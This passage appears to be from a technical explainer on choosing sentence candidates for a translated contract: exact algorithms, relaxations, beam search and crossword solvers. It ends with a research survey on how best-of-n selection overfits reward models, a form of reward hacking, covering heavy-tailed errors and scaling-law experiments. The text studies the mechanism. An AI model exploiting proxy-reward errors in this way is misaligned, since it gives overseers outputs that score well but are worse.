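Although the rental contract has 1.2 × 10²⁴ possible versions, a laptop can find the best one under a word limit in a fraction of a second. Which method works depends on how the sentences affect each other. A word limit links them only through a running total, and a rating of how well each sentence leads into the next links only neighbours, so both cases have fast exact algorithms. A reward model that scores the assembled document can link every sentence to every other, in which case a system usually has to settle for an approximate answer.

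### Removing dominated candidates

A candidate is *dominated* if another version of the same sentence scores at least as high, uses no more words, and has the same effect on every other rule. Suppose one version scores 0.84 with 22 words and another scores 0.80 with 24. If both use "tenant", the system can delete the second, because replacing it with the first raises the score of any document that contains it and never breaks a rule. If the second uses "lessee", the system has to keep it, since the rest of the contract may have to use that term.

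One pass through each pool, from shortest to longest, removes the dominated candidates by keeping only those that score higher than every shorter one. At least one of the best possible documents can always be built from the candidates that remain. If length and reward were unrelated, the k-th shortest candidate would remain with probability 1/k, so an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/16, or about 3.4, of the 16 would be left. Twenty such pools would allow about 38 billion documents on average, which a computer checking a billion per second could get through in under a minute.

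Real pools will probably shrink less, because longer versions often score higher for including more detail. In the three-sentence example, no candidate is dominated. The test is also no longer safe if the score includes how well two sentences fit together, because a version that scores lower on its own may follow better from the sentence before it.

### Dynamic programming over the word budget

*Dynamic programming* solves a large problem by solving smaller ones and saving the results. When the program chooses an eleventh sentence under a word limit, only the total word count and total reward of the first ten matter. So it needs to store only the highest-reward selection for each word count.

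Let Vᵢ(w) be the highest total reward for the first i sentences using at most w words. Then:

Vᵢ(w) = maxₖ [rᵢ(k) + Vᵢ₋₁(w − wᵢ(k))]

For each version k of sentence i, the program looks up the best result for the earlier sentences with the remaining words, and keeps the best sum. Here is the last step for the three-sentence example, whose limit is 60 words:

| Version of sentence 3 | Words left for sentences 1 and 2 | Their best reward | Total |
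|---|---|---|---|
| a (6 points, 25 words) | 35 | 11 | 17 |
| b (5 points, 15 words) | 45 | 14 | 19 |
| c (4 points, 10 words) | 50 | 16 | **20** |

The program then traces back which versions produced the 16, and gets a, b, c.

For the contract, it makes 128,000 updates (400 word counts × 16 candidates × 20 sentences), and the result is exact. The finished table also contains the best score for every limit below 400, so the company can see, without rerunning it, how much reward a shorter contract would lose.

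This method works only if the total is a sum over sentences and the lengths are whole numbers. The number of updates is proportional to the length limit, so a limit of 2,400 characters takes six times as many as a limit of 400 words. If both limits apply at once, the number is proportional to their product and comes to 307 million, which is still manageable. Adding a third or fourth limit soon makes it unmanageable.

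To enforce the term rule, the program runs once without the "lessee" candidates and once without the "tenant" candidates, then keeps the better document. This at most doubles the work. A glossary with ten independent choices between two terms would need 1,024 runs, or about 131 million updates.

### The Viterbi algorithm for neighbouring sentences

The *Viterbi algorithm* uses dynamic programming to choose sentences when the score includes ratings of how well neighbouring sentences fit together. It saves the best partial document ending in each candidate sentence, rather than the best document for each word count. For each version of sentence 5, it tries all 16 versions of sentence 4, adds the total saved for that version of sentence 4, the pair's rating and the reward for sentence 5, and keeps the option with the highest sum.

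For the contract, the algorithm uses all 4,864 pair scores. Adding them takes almost no time, but a language model may need minutes or hours to produce them. The result is exact if each score involves only two neighbouring sentences. Scoring three consecutive sentences at a time would require 18 × 4,096 = 73,728 scores.

Pair ratings alone can't enforce the term rule. In the three-sentence example, sentence 2 uses neither term, so a check of neighbours would miss the conflict between "tenant" in sentence 1 and "lessee" in sentence 3. Two separate runs, one for each term, solve this problem too. To enforce the word limit as well, the program saves the best partial document for each combination of last candidate and word count, which takes about 1.9 million updates (4,864 × 400).

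Rush and Collins (2014) explain in *A Tutorial on Dual Decomposition and Lagrangian Relaxation for Inference* that dynamic programming is exact whenever the links between choices form a tree, which is a network without loops. With loops, the general problem is hard in the same sense as the knapsack problem. Adding a penalty for repeating a phrase in sentences 2 and 18 creates a loop, because those sentences are already linked through the ones between them. The program can handle one such penalty by running once for each version of sentence 2, but this approach becomes intractable with penalties between all pairs of sentences.

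### General-purpose solvers

An integer-programming solver accepts any combination of linear rules and scores. It usually starts by allowing fractions of candidate sentences to be selected. In the three-sentence example, the best fractional document uses 1a, 2b, 60% of 3c and 40% of 3b. It has exactly 60 words and scores 20.4. No real document can score higher, because every real document is also allowed in the fractional problem.

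If the solver cannot find the answer from there, it splits the problem in two, for example by requiring 3b in one branch and forbidding it in the other. It abandons a branch when its fractional score is no better than the score of the best real document found so far. This method, called *branch and bound*, gives an exact answer if it finishes. If someone stops it early, it still gives the best document it has found and a limit on how much better any other could be. The running time is hard to predict. A few hundred variables with one budget should be easy, but many interlocking rules can make the number of branches grow very large.

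Rush and Collins mention two older uses of solvers that also apply to reranking. In 2001, Germann and colleagues used a solver on short sentences to measure how often a faster, greedy translation program missed the best translation. A developer could test any approximate method below the same way. In 2006, Riedel and Clarke added constraints only when needed. For a contract with thousands of possible repeated phrases, a developer could solve the problem without the repetition rules, add only the rules that the answer breaks, and solve again.

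### Putting a price on words

*Lagrangian relaxation* replaces a difficult constraint with a multiplier, here a penalty λ on every word. The program can then choose each sentence independently, taking the version with the highest net score (its reward minus λ times its length) from each pool. For the contract, it compares 320 net scores for each value of λ it tries.

The method also produces an upper bound on the reward of any permitted document, which is the sum of the highest net scores plus λ times the word limit. The bound holds because a permitted document's reward is its net score plus λ times the number of words it uses. Its net score can't exceed the sum of the highest net scores, and it uses no more words than the limit. Rush and Collins prove the bound for constraints that are equations, and this argument extends it to a limit as long as λ isn't negative.

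In the three-sentence example, different prices give these results:

| Price per word | Selection | Words | Reward | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a, a, a | 83 | 23 | 23 |
| 0.15 | a, b, b | 63 | 21 | 20.55 |
| 0.20 | tie | 48 to 63 | 18 to 21 | 20.4 |
| 0.25 | b, b, c | 48 | 18 | 21 |

The lowest bound is 20.4, at a Lagrange multiplier of 0.2. This equals the solver's fractional score, and Rush and Collins prove that the lowest bound always equals the score of the best fractional solution to a suitable linear program. Rewards in the example are whole numbers, so no permitted document can score more than 20. The document a, b, c scores 20, so it is optimal.

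But no penalty per word makes a, b, c the only best selection. Just below 0.2, the best selection has 63 words, three over the limit. Just above 0.2, it has 48 words and scores only 18. At exactly 0.2, versions a and b of sentence 1 tie, and so do versions b and c of sentence 3, so four selections tie for the best net score. The program has to break the ties itself. It can start from the 63-word selection and shorten tied sentences until the text fits. Shortening sentence 3 leaves a score of 20, and shortening sentence 1 leaves 19.

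Any selection that scores highest under some per-word penalty and stays within the limit falls short of the bound by exactly the penalty times the number of unused words. This gap is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 for a, b, c and 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 for b, b, c. A system can therefore report how far its document could be from the best one, even if it never finds it. For a long document with a single budget, the gap tends to be small, because the best fractional solution needs to mix versions in at most one sentence.

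### Prices on other rules

We can also handle the term rule by adjusting scores. Suppose we use dynamic programming to enforce the 60-word limit, but subtract 1.5 points for "tenant" in sentence 1 and add 1.5 points for "tenant" in sentence 3. The adjustments cancel in any consistent document, so its score doesn't change. The mixed document a, b, c drops from 20 to 18.5, and the best document mixed the other way rises from 16 to 17.5. The consistent document b, b, b stays at 19 and ties with b, a, c for the highest score. This proves that 19 is the best possible score under both rules.

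To find such prices automatically, Rush and Collins start them at zero. The program then repeatedly finds the best selection at the current prices and changes each price in the direction that discourages the violation. The bound approaches its minimum if the step sizes shrink towards zero but their sum is infinite. If a selection found this way satisfies all the equations, it is optimal, but one that only stays within a limit may not be. For example, at 0.25 per word, b, b, c is within the word limit but scores two points less than the best document.

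*Dual decomposition* uses two algorithms that each handle part of the problem. For example, one could choose a document within the word limit while ignoring terms, and the other could choose one with consistent terms while ignoring length. Each counts half of every reward. In the first round, they select a, b, c and a, a, a, which differ in sentences 2 and 3, and their scores add up to a bound of 21.5. For each candidate chosen by only one algorithm, the program then lowers the candidate's score in that algorithm and raises it by the same amount in the other. With changes of half a point, the bound in the second round is 20.5. If both algorithms ever choose the same document, that document is optimal.

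Rush and Collins report on experiments from 2010 that used this method to combine a grammatical parser with a program that labels parts of speech. The two agreed on more than 99% of sentences, and on over 94% within ten rounds, and whenever they agreed the answer was provably optimal. Handling both models in one dynamic program would have multiplied the parser's work by more than 15,000 with only five parts of speech. The rental contract doesn't need dual decomposition, since one table with 1.9 million updates covers the word limit and the neighbour ratings. The method becomes useful when the combined table is too large. The algorithms are not guaranteed to agree, but the bound holds even if they don't.

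### Greedy choice and local search

A simpler method starts with the best version of every sentence and repeatedly makes the replacement that loses the least reward per word saved. In the three-sentence example, it first shortens sentences 2 and 3, each at a loss of 0.1 points per word. This leaves 63 words and 21 points. It then reaches the same tie as before, because shortening sentence 1 and further shortening sentence 3 would each lose 0.2 points per word. It ends with 19 or 20 points, depending on which it picks.

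Breaking ties in favour of the smaller total loss gives 20 points here, but that rule isn't always right. With a limit of 57 words, shortening sentence 3 first leaves 58 words, so the program has to shorten sentence 1 as well and ends with 18 points, while the best document has 19. A final pass that uses leftover words would fix this by restoring the longer version of sentence 3.

That final pass is a *local search*, which tries changes to a complete document and keeps those that raise the score. The contract has only 300 possible single replacements, 15 for each sentence. Local search works with any score, including one from a reward model that reads the whole text, but it can stop before it finds the best document. In the three-sentence example, the selection c, b, a uses "tenant" twice and scores 17. Every single replacement either breaks a rule or lowers the score, and reaching 19 requires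 changing sentences 1 and 3 at the same time. To make such changes possible, the program could try all 42,750 ways to replace two of the contract's sentences, or include a move that switches the term everywhere.

Cambridge University's entry in the 2019 WMT translation competition used a search of this kind (Stahlberg, Saunders and colleagues, 2019, *CUED@WMT19*). The system started with the top translation of each sentence and replaced sentences one at a time to raise a score that combined the translation model's score with that of a language model that scored the whole document. It began with the sentence whose two best translations had the closest scores, where a change would lower the translation score least, and stopped when the loss in translation score passed a threshold.

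BLEU, an automatic measure of word overlap with human translations, rose only slightly when the system used four translation models together, from 49.1 to 49.3 for English to German and from 48.5 to 48.6 for German to English. With a single large model, it fell by 0.4 and 0.3 points, respectively. An exact search on the same scores would have shown whether the search or the scoring limited the gains, but the paper doesn't include one.

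### Beam search over sentences

When a language model scores each sentence given everything before it, the Viterbi algorithm no longer applies, because the score of sentence 12 may depend on sentence 3. Beam search still works, with whole sentences in place of tokens. It extends each of a few partial documents with every candidate for the next sentence and keeps the best results.

Beam search is not guaranteed to find the best combination, and under hard constraints it may find none. In the three-sentence example with both rules, a beam of two keeps the two highest-scoring openings, 1a + 2a and 1a + 2b. Neither leaves room for the 25-word "tenant" version of sentence 3, so the search returns nothing. A beam of three also keeps 1b + 2a and finds the best score, 19. It is better to check whether each partial document can still be finished within the constraints. The shortest consistent ending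 after 1a brings the text to 65 words, which is over the limit, so the program can drop 1a immediately. A beam of two then finds 19 as well.

Yu, Sartran and colleagues (2019), in *Better Document-Level Machine Translation with Bayes' Rule*, used beam search to translate Chinese documents into English. They scored translations using the *noisy channel* approach, which combines two models. A language model estimates the probability of each English sentence given the previous ones, and a reverse translation model estimates the probability of each Chinese sentence given its English translation. The score also included the original Chinese-to-English model's probability and a term for length.

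The system generated 50 candidates per sentence and kept five partial documents, so it scored up to 250 continuations for each sentence. This took about 90 seconds per document on one of Google's specialised processors. On one set of documents, BLEU was 49.8 for the underlying translation model, 51.3 when the system reranked each sentence separately, and 52.0 when it reranked them together. Reranking therefore produced most of the gain even without considering the links between sentences.

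BLEU is poor at detecting inconsistency between sentences, so Yu and colleagues also asked four native English speakers to compare the two rerankers on 50 documents where the outputs differed substantially. By majority vote, the document reranker did better on 25, worse on 13, and equally well on 12. Yu and colleagues call this significant on a one-sided test, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.07. In the paper's examples, the document reranker's output has more consistent tenses and plurals, which Chinese often leaves to context.

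The experiments also show that fluency can't be the only link between sentences. Adding the language model to the original translation model, without the reverse translation model, did not improve the translations, and giving the language model more weight made them worse.

### Crosswords

Crossword-solving programs are a clear example of choosing among candidates under interlocking hard constraints. Each clue has a pool of possible answers, and answers that cross must have the same letter in the shared square.

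Wallace, Tomlin and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Crossword Solving*, describe the Berkeley Crossword Solver. A neural network scores about 438,000 known answers against each clue. The right answer was among the top 1,000 for 94.6% of clues in *New York Times* puzzles. The program then combines these scores with the crossing letters by *belief propagation*:

1. Each clue starts with a probability for every candidate answer.
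2. For each square, the program works out how likely each letter is according to the across clue and according to the down clue.
3. It uses the down clue's letter probabilities to update the across answers, and the reverse. If the down answers make T very likely, across answers without a T in that square become less likely.
4. It repeats the exchange until the probabilities settle, usually after five to ten rounds. This takes about ten seconds.
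5. It fills in the most probable answer in the grid, removes every crossing answer that conflicts with it, and continues with the next.

A crossword grid contains many loops, so belief propagation on it is only approximate. Wallace and colleagues sought the grid with the highest *expected overlap*, which is the expected number of correct answers. They chose this over the grid with the highest total score, which an integer program could find.

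The grid most likely to be entirely right can differ from the grid with the highest expected number of correct answers. Suppose there are ten clues and three possible grids. Grid A has probability 0.4 and shares no answers with the others. Grids B and C have probability 0.3 each and differ in only one answer. Grid A is the most likely to be entirely right, but its expected number of correct answers is only 4, while Grid B's is 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.7. Minimum Bayes risk decoding follows the same logic when it picks the translation most similar to the others.

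Wallace and colleagues' second reason for this choice is that it avoids strange grids with spuriously high scores. A grid can get the highest total because the network made a few large mistakes that happen to fit together. An answer that is probable across many grids doesn't depend on one such coincidence. The same concern applies to the contract, because an exact algorithm guarantees the highest proxy reward, and that reward can be high because of the reward model's mistakes.

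The solver completed 82% of *New York Times* puzzles without an error, compared with 71% for Dr.Fill, the best earlier program.

### When the candidate list is fixed too early

All the algorithms so far choose from fixed pools. In *Language Models are Crossword Solvers*, Saha, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) instead had a language model write new candidates during the search. Their program prompts the model to answer every clue, keeps the largest group of connected answers that fit together, and prompts it again for the other clues with the known letters filled in. With GPT-4-Turbo, the program reached 93% accuracy on Monday puzzles from the *New York Times* and solved 48 out of 100 puzzles without an error.

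The case against fixed lists is stronger for British cryptic crosswords, whose clues hide a definition inside misleading wordplay. In *DARMOK*, Chatterjee (2026) asked three models for up to ten answers to each of 18 clues that an earlier version of the program had missed. Of the 99 correct answers, 96 came first or second in the list. The 1,296 attempts in positions three to ten produced only three, so a longer list added almost nothing. Crossings can't always correct a bad list either, because 40% to 50% of the letters in each answer in a standard *Times* grid have no crossing word.

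Asking again with the crossing letters worked much better, solving 63 of 71 clues that had failed at first. The letters don't account for all of that improvement, because some of the clues would probably have been solved on any second attempt, and many of the requests also included a list of dictionary words that fitted the letters. Asking again about clues that were already solved was harmful, because each model kept the right answer only 88% to 95% of the time.

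Chatterjee also found that accepting answers as they arrived spread errors, because a quick wrong answer put false letters into the grid and later requests included them. The newer version waits for a whole round of answers, scores each by how many models proposed it and how well it fits the crossings accepted earlier, and rebuilds the grid from scratch. On 40 hard puzzles, this raised correct answers from 1,156 to 1,174 and cut blanks from 33 to 15. At the *Times* championship in London in October 2026, the program solved all seven puzzles without an error and faster than any human competitor.

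For the contract, this supports changing the prompt when no version of a sentence fits, rather than resampling with the same prompt. A strong model may also make separate pools unnecessary for short texts. Chatterjee gave GPT-6 Astra seven championship puzzles, each in a single prompt, and it solved all seven perfectly on each of three attempts.

### Cheap scores first, expensive scores last

A judge that reads the whole contract may be able to rate only 50 assembled versions within the budget. The system can use sentence scores and one of the exact algorithms to produce a shortlist for the judge to choose from. In the three-sentence example with both rules, (b, b, b) and (b, a, c) tie at 19, and the judge could decide between them.

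An integer program can produce a shortlist by running repeatedly, with a new constraint added after each run. For a 20-sentence contract, the constraint should require each new version to differ from every earlier one in a minimum number of sentences, such as five. If it ruled out only exact repeats, the top 50 versions would probably be nearly identical, with one or two sentences changed. The requirement is linear because it limits the sum of the variables chosen for an earlier version to at most 15 in the new one.

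A shortlist can sometimes be proven to contain the best document. Suppose the final score is the sum of the sentence scores plus a document score between 0 and 1.5. With only the 60-word limit, a, b, c has a sentence total of 20. If the judge adds 0.2, its final score is 20.2. Two documents have a sentence total of 19 and could reach 20.5, so the judge has to rate them too. Suppose their final scores are 20.0 and 19.4. All other documents have sentence totals of at most 18 and can't exceed 19.5, so the search can stop after three ratings. In a full contract, thousands of versions may have sentence totals within 1.5 points of the highest. The shortlist is then only a heuristic, because the judge cannot recover a good document that the sentence scores left out.

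The system can also stage pair ratings by first narrowing each sentence to its four most promising versions, so that the 19 joins need 304 ratings instead of 4,864. It should choose the four to include both terms and a range of lengths, because the four with the highest rewards might all be too long.

The last stage of the Berkeley solver used a second, slower model that reads and writes individual characters. Starting from a complete grid, the program proposed changes to one or two letters, scored the resulting answers with this model, applied the best change, and repeated this until no change improved the score. Across 234 puzzles, 243 of these changes improved accuracy and 31 reduced it. The program scored a change only if belief propagation gave each new letter a probability of at least 1%, or if the result could be split into English words. Wallace and colleagues restricted the changes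 this way to save time, and also because scoring every nearby grid would inevitably turn up nonsense that the model rated higher than the right answer.

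## Why selection overfits a reward model

The top-scoring candidate in a large pool probably has a score that is too high, because an error that raises a candidate's score makes it more likely to win. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Some kinds of error only cause the winner to be overrated, but others can make the top-scoring of 1,000 candidates worse than the top-scoring of 10.

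### Noise alone

Suppose each candidate's proxy score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41 points. The best of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, which is 2.50 points. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winner's lead, and the winner's true quality is 1.25 points above the mean.

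| Candidates | How much better the winner looks | How much better it is |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

Gao and colleagues give the general rule for normal errors:

expected true lead = proxy lead × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If the variance of the reward model's error is three times the variance of quality, the highest-scoring of 16 texts appears 3.53 points better than average but is only 0.88 points better.

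In both cases the winner's expected quality rises with every extra candidate, although this kind of noise wastes computation. But Gao and colleagues saw quality fall in their experiments, and they concluded that some other kind of error must be involved.

### Errors that make quality fall

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show which errors can cause a decline. Rank everything the reference model might write by proxy score, and let Q(u) be the average true reward of texts that score higher than a share u of the output. The winner's rank u has the same density as in the KL formula, n·uⁿ⁻¹, so its average true reward is:

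V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du

If Q never falls, V never falls either. Quality can decline only if texts get worse on average as their scores rise over some range. That range can be small. For n = 64, about half the winners come from the top 1% of scores, and a fault there would barely change the result of a benchmark that averages over all candidates.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. This holds if Q changes direction at most once, but not in general. Suppose texts are bad in the bottom half of the ranking, good from there to the 90th percentile, bad again up to the 99.9th, and good above that. The chance of returning a good text is 40% for n = 1, rises to 61% for n = 3, falls to 5% for n = 50, and rises again to 63% for n = 1,000. Gui and colleagues prove the weaker statement that V changes direction no more often than Q does.

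The shape of Q depends on the errors. Suppose half the candidates are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The score is the true reward plus an error. The table gives the probability that a candidate with a given score is good, for four kinds of error:

| Score | Normal | Laplace | Student's t | Normal, but twice as wide for bad candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
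| 1 | 62% | 73% | 64% | 69% |
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% | 14% |
| 7 | 99.8% | 73% | 64% | under 0.01% |
| 30 | nearly 100% | 73% | 53% | nearly 0% |

To score 4, a good candidate needs an error of 3 and a bad one needs an error of 4. Under a normal distribution, an error of 4 is 33 times less likely than an error of 3, so the candidate is almost certainly good. Laplace errors become rarer at a constant rate, so beyond a certain point a higher score gives no further information about whether the candidate is good.

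Student's t distribution (here with three degrees of freedom) has *heavy tails*, meaning that very large errors are far more common than under a normal distribution. An error of 30 is almost as likely as an error of 29, so a score of 30 is only weak evidence of quality, and the probability falls back towards the 50% of a random pick.

In the last column, all the errors are normal, but they are larger for bad candidates. Very high scores then come almost entirely from bad candidates, and strong selection does worse than picking at random. Real reward models plausibly behave this way, because they learn from typical texts and so are likely to make larger errors on unusual ones, many of which are bad. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

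Gui and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for any bounded true reward. In their simulations with up to 512 candidates, quality began to fall whenever the errors followed a t distribution with six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at 512, although the theory predicts that it eventually falls there too. So even if quality rises up to the largest pool tested, it may still fall in larger ones.

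### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

The best-known result on heavy-tailed errors concerns training rather than reranking. Developers who train a language model to earn a higher reward usually penalise its KL divergence from the original model, hoping to limit how much it can exploit the reward model's errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if those errors are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence and no gain in true reward. It can do this by very occasionally producing texts with enormous scores, because heavy tails make such texts common enough that the penalty doesn't prevent it.

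Best-of-n cannot make that kind of change because it can make a text at most n times as likely. But Kwa and colleagues also study a system that accepts only texts above a score threshold, which is closer to reranking. As the threshold rises, true reward returns to its average if the errors are independent of quality and heavy-tailed, with sufficiently heavier tails than quality has.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normal. Its scores on random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would add 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03 points. These results suggest that the errors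 are light-tailed but don't prove it, because the tests measured scores and not errors.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, conclude that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem. They prove that its expected proxy reward grows no faster than about (log n)^(1/θ), where θ is 2 for normal tails and below 1 for heavy ones. However, this bound does not stop the true reward from returning to its average, which Gui and colleagues' theorem predicts for independent errors with θ below 1.

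Light tails alone do not guarantee a good result either. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error is independent of quality. In one of its examples, selection drives quality towards zero, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. In the last column of the table above, normal errors also produce the worst result of the four.

### The founding measurement

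Gao and colleagues measured the decline in 2022. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote the responses. A gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of them, always marking the higher-scoring response as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing.

They found that gold reward under best-of-n follows a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and R the gain in gold reward over an unselected response. Then:

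R = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to n = 1,000 candidates, and its prediction held when they tested it with up to 60,000.

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β), where the gain reaches its maximum of α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

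For example, suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Candidates | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these invented constants, 16 candidates give 90% of the maximum gain. The gain declines slowly after the peak because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. It would fall to zero at about 24 million candidates.

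Gao and colleagues think the two constants reflect different kinds of error. Ordinary noise makes α smaller than the slope of the proxy reward, as in the first table of this section. They attribute β mainly to unusual texts on which the proxy is unreliable. Larger proxies had smaller β, so they withstood stronger selection.

More training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training a proxy on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but training it on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially. A 6-billion-parameter language model gained less from selection than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because its responses were better to begin with, but gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both.

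The curve is an average over many prompts, and results on single prompts are much more erratic. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, the top-scoring response out of 10 gave the right answer, a sponge. The top-scoring response out of 100 described a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a below-average gold score. The top-scoring response out of 30,000 was about potholes, and its gold score was slightly higher than that of the sponge answer.

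That last rating shows that the gold model makes mistakes too. Selection can favour texts that the gold model rates higher than people would, and Gao and colleagues' experiment can't measure that effect.

### Newer experiments

Declines were much steeper in some later experiments. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 responses per problem from Llama-3.2-3B and chose among them with OASST, a 2023 reward model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 responses. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Accuracy on GSM8K also rose and then fell with two small reward models from 2025. Yu and colleagues attribute the decline to unusual responses outside the reward model's training data.

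Gui and colleagues found far fewer failures in smaller pools. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of responses by score was at least as good as the average response. All six exceptions involved writing code. In one, quality peaked at two candidates and then fell. In three others, any selection lowered quality. Selecting with InternLM2-7B lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points between 1 and 32 candidates, and selecting with Nemotron-340B, one of the largest reward models in the test, lowered it by 8.

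The difference in pool size may explain part of the contrast, since the best of 32 candidates rarely scores as high as the best of 512. The language models, tasks and reward models also differed. Gui and colleagues' results are the closer comparison for pools of 16 sentences, though none of their tasks was translation.

Average quality can also improve while the number of bad winners grows. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) used 1,000 prompts made from film reviews. Average true reward rose with the number of candidates, but the number of unacceptable responses that the reward model rated as good also rose, from 104 with one candidate to 210 with 32. In a contract translation, one confidently mistranslated clause may matter more than slightly better wording in the other 19 sentences.

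Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the 2022 design with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They wanted to know how far selection can go with a given amount of training data. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as:

√min(log M, K)

Here M is the number of human comparisons and K is the KL divergence. Once K passes log M, further selection does not help, because the comparisons do not contain enough information to guide it. The formula closely fitted their results, both for best-of-n and for another method of optimisation. It also implies that a small improvement requires much more data, since going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 11%.

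A more accurate reward model may also give worse results in training. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories that a judge model preferred. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight comparisons, the language models trained with them had lower peak scores from a larger gold judge. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, a follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive, and training can change a model's output much more than reranking does. Still, the result is a reason to test a reward model on the texts it selects as well as on a fixed benchmark.

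### What joint selection adds

None of these experiments chose sentences jointly, so the effect on the rental contract is calculated here, not measured. Best-of-16 in each of its 20 sentences shifts the document's distribution by up to 36.7 nats. To shift it as far by choosing among n complete translations, a system would need log n − 1 = 36.7, or about 2 × 10¹⁶ translations.

Gao and colleagues' curve describes one score that selects among complete responses. With the invented constants above, it predicts a gain of about −3 at 36.7 nats. That prediction doesn't apply if each sentence has its own score and no rule links the sentences, because each score then only picks the best of 16. Each sentence is at d = 1.35, where the predicted gain is 0.90.

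Suppose one sentence candidate in 10,000 is bad but gets a very high score. A pool of 16 contains such a candidate 0.16% of the time, and at least one of the 20 pools contains one 3% of the time. The damage is then usually limited to one sentence. If a system could instead sample 2 × 10¹⁶ complete translations, even a fault that affected one in a trillion would appear about 20,000 times, and the system would return one of the faulty translations.

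Separate sentence scores still overstate the quality of the document. Random errors usually cancel when a system adds up 20 scores, but selection makes the average error positive for every sentence, so the errors accumulate. Under the normal noise described earlier, the contract scores 50 points higher than an unselected one but is only 25 points better. A consistent bias also accumulates. If the reward model gives slightly higher scores to stiff legal phrasing, all 20 sentences will tend to be stiff.

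The risk of overfitting is much greater when one reward model scores the assembled document and an algorithm searches all 1.2 × 10²⁴ combinations of sentences, because the score can then contain errors specific to one combination. The largest of that many independent normal errors would be about 10 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.8 for the largest of 16. Contracts that share most of their sentences will have similar errors, so the real figure is lower, but the search would still favour texts with scores far beyond anything in the reward model's training data. Scoring pairs of neighbouring sentences carries an intermediate risk, since each join has only 256 possible pairs and the largest of that many independent errors averages 2.8 standard deviations above the mean.

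Total divergence hardly reflects this difference. No method of choosing from these pools can move the document by more than 20 × log 16 = 55 nats, only one and a half times 36.7. The amount of selection based on each score matters more. When the sentences are chosen separately, each sentence score determines at most 1.84 nats of selection, while a single document score could determine nearly all 55.

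Limiting the number of documents scored does not necessarily limit the selection pressure either. Suppose the document score is a sum of normally distributed sentence scores. A local search can then find the best of the 1.2 × 10²⁴ combinations by trying each of the 300 single replacements once. The result is on average 7.9 standard deviations above a random combination. Random sampling would have to score about 700 trillion independent documents to find one that high. If the document model instead picks from a shortlist of 50 contracts produced by the sentence scores, at most 50 of its errors can affect the result.

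Reward models mostly learn from continuous texts, so their scores may also be unreliable for a document assembled from 20 sentences from separate drafts. Gui and colleagues found that the format of the input can matter. They had a reward model called Tulu score 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. In the normal format, accuracy showed no clear decline as the number of candidates grew. When the input contained only the answer, without the question, accuracy peaked at four candidates and then fell by 6 percentage points. Hiding the question but keeping the usual chat format caused no clear decline, so the unfamiliar format may have done more harm than the missing question.

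A developer should therefore test a document score on the contracts the search returns. Human ratings of 16 ordinary translations would show whether the score can choose among them, but would give little evidence of whether it is reliable for the highest-scoring of 10²⁴ combinations.

### How constraints change the pressure

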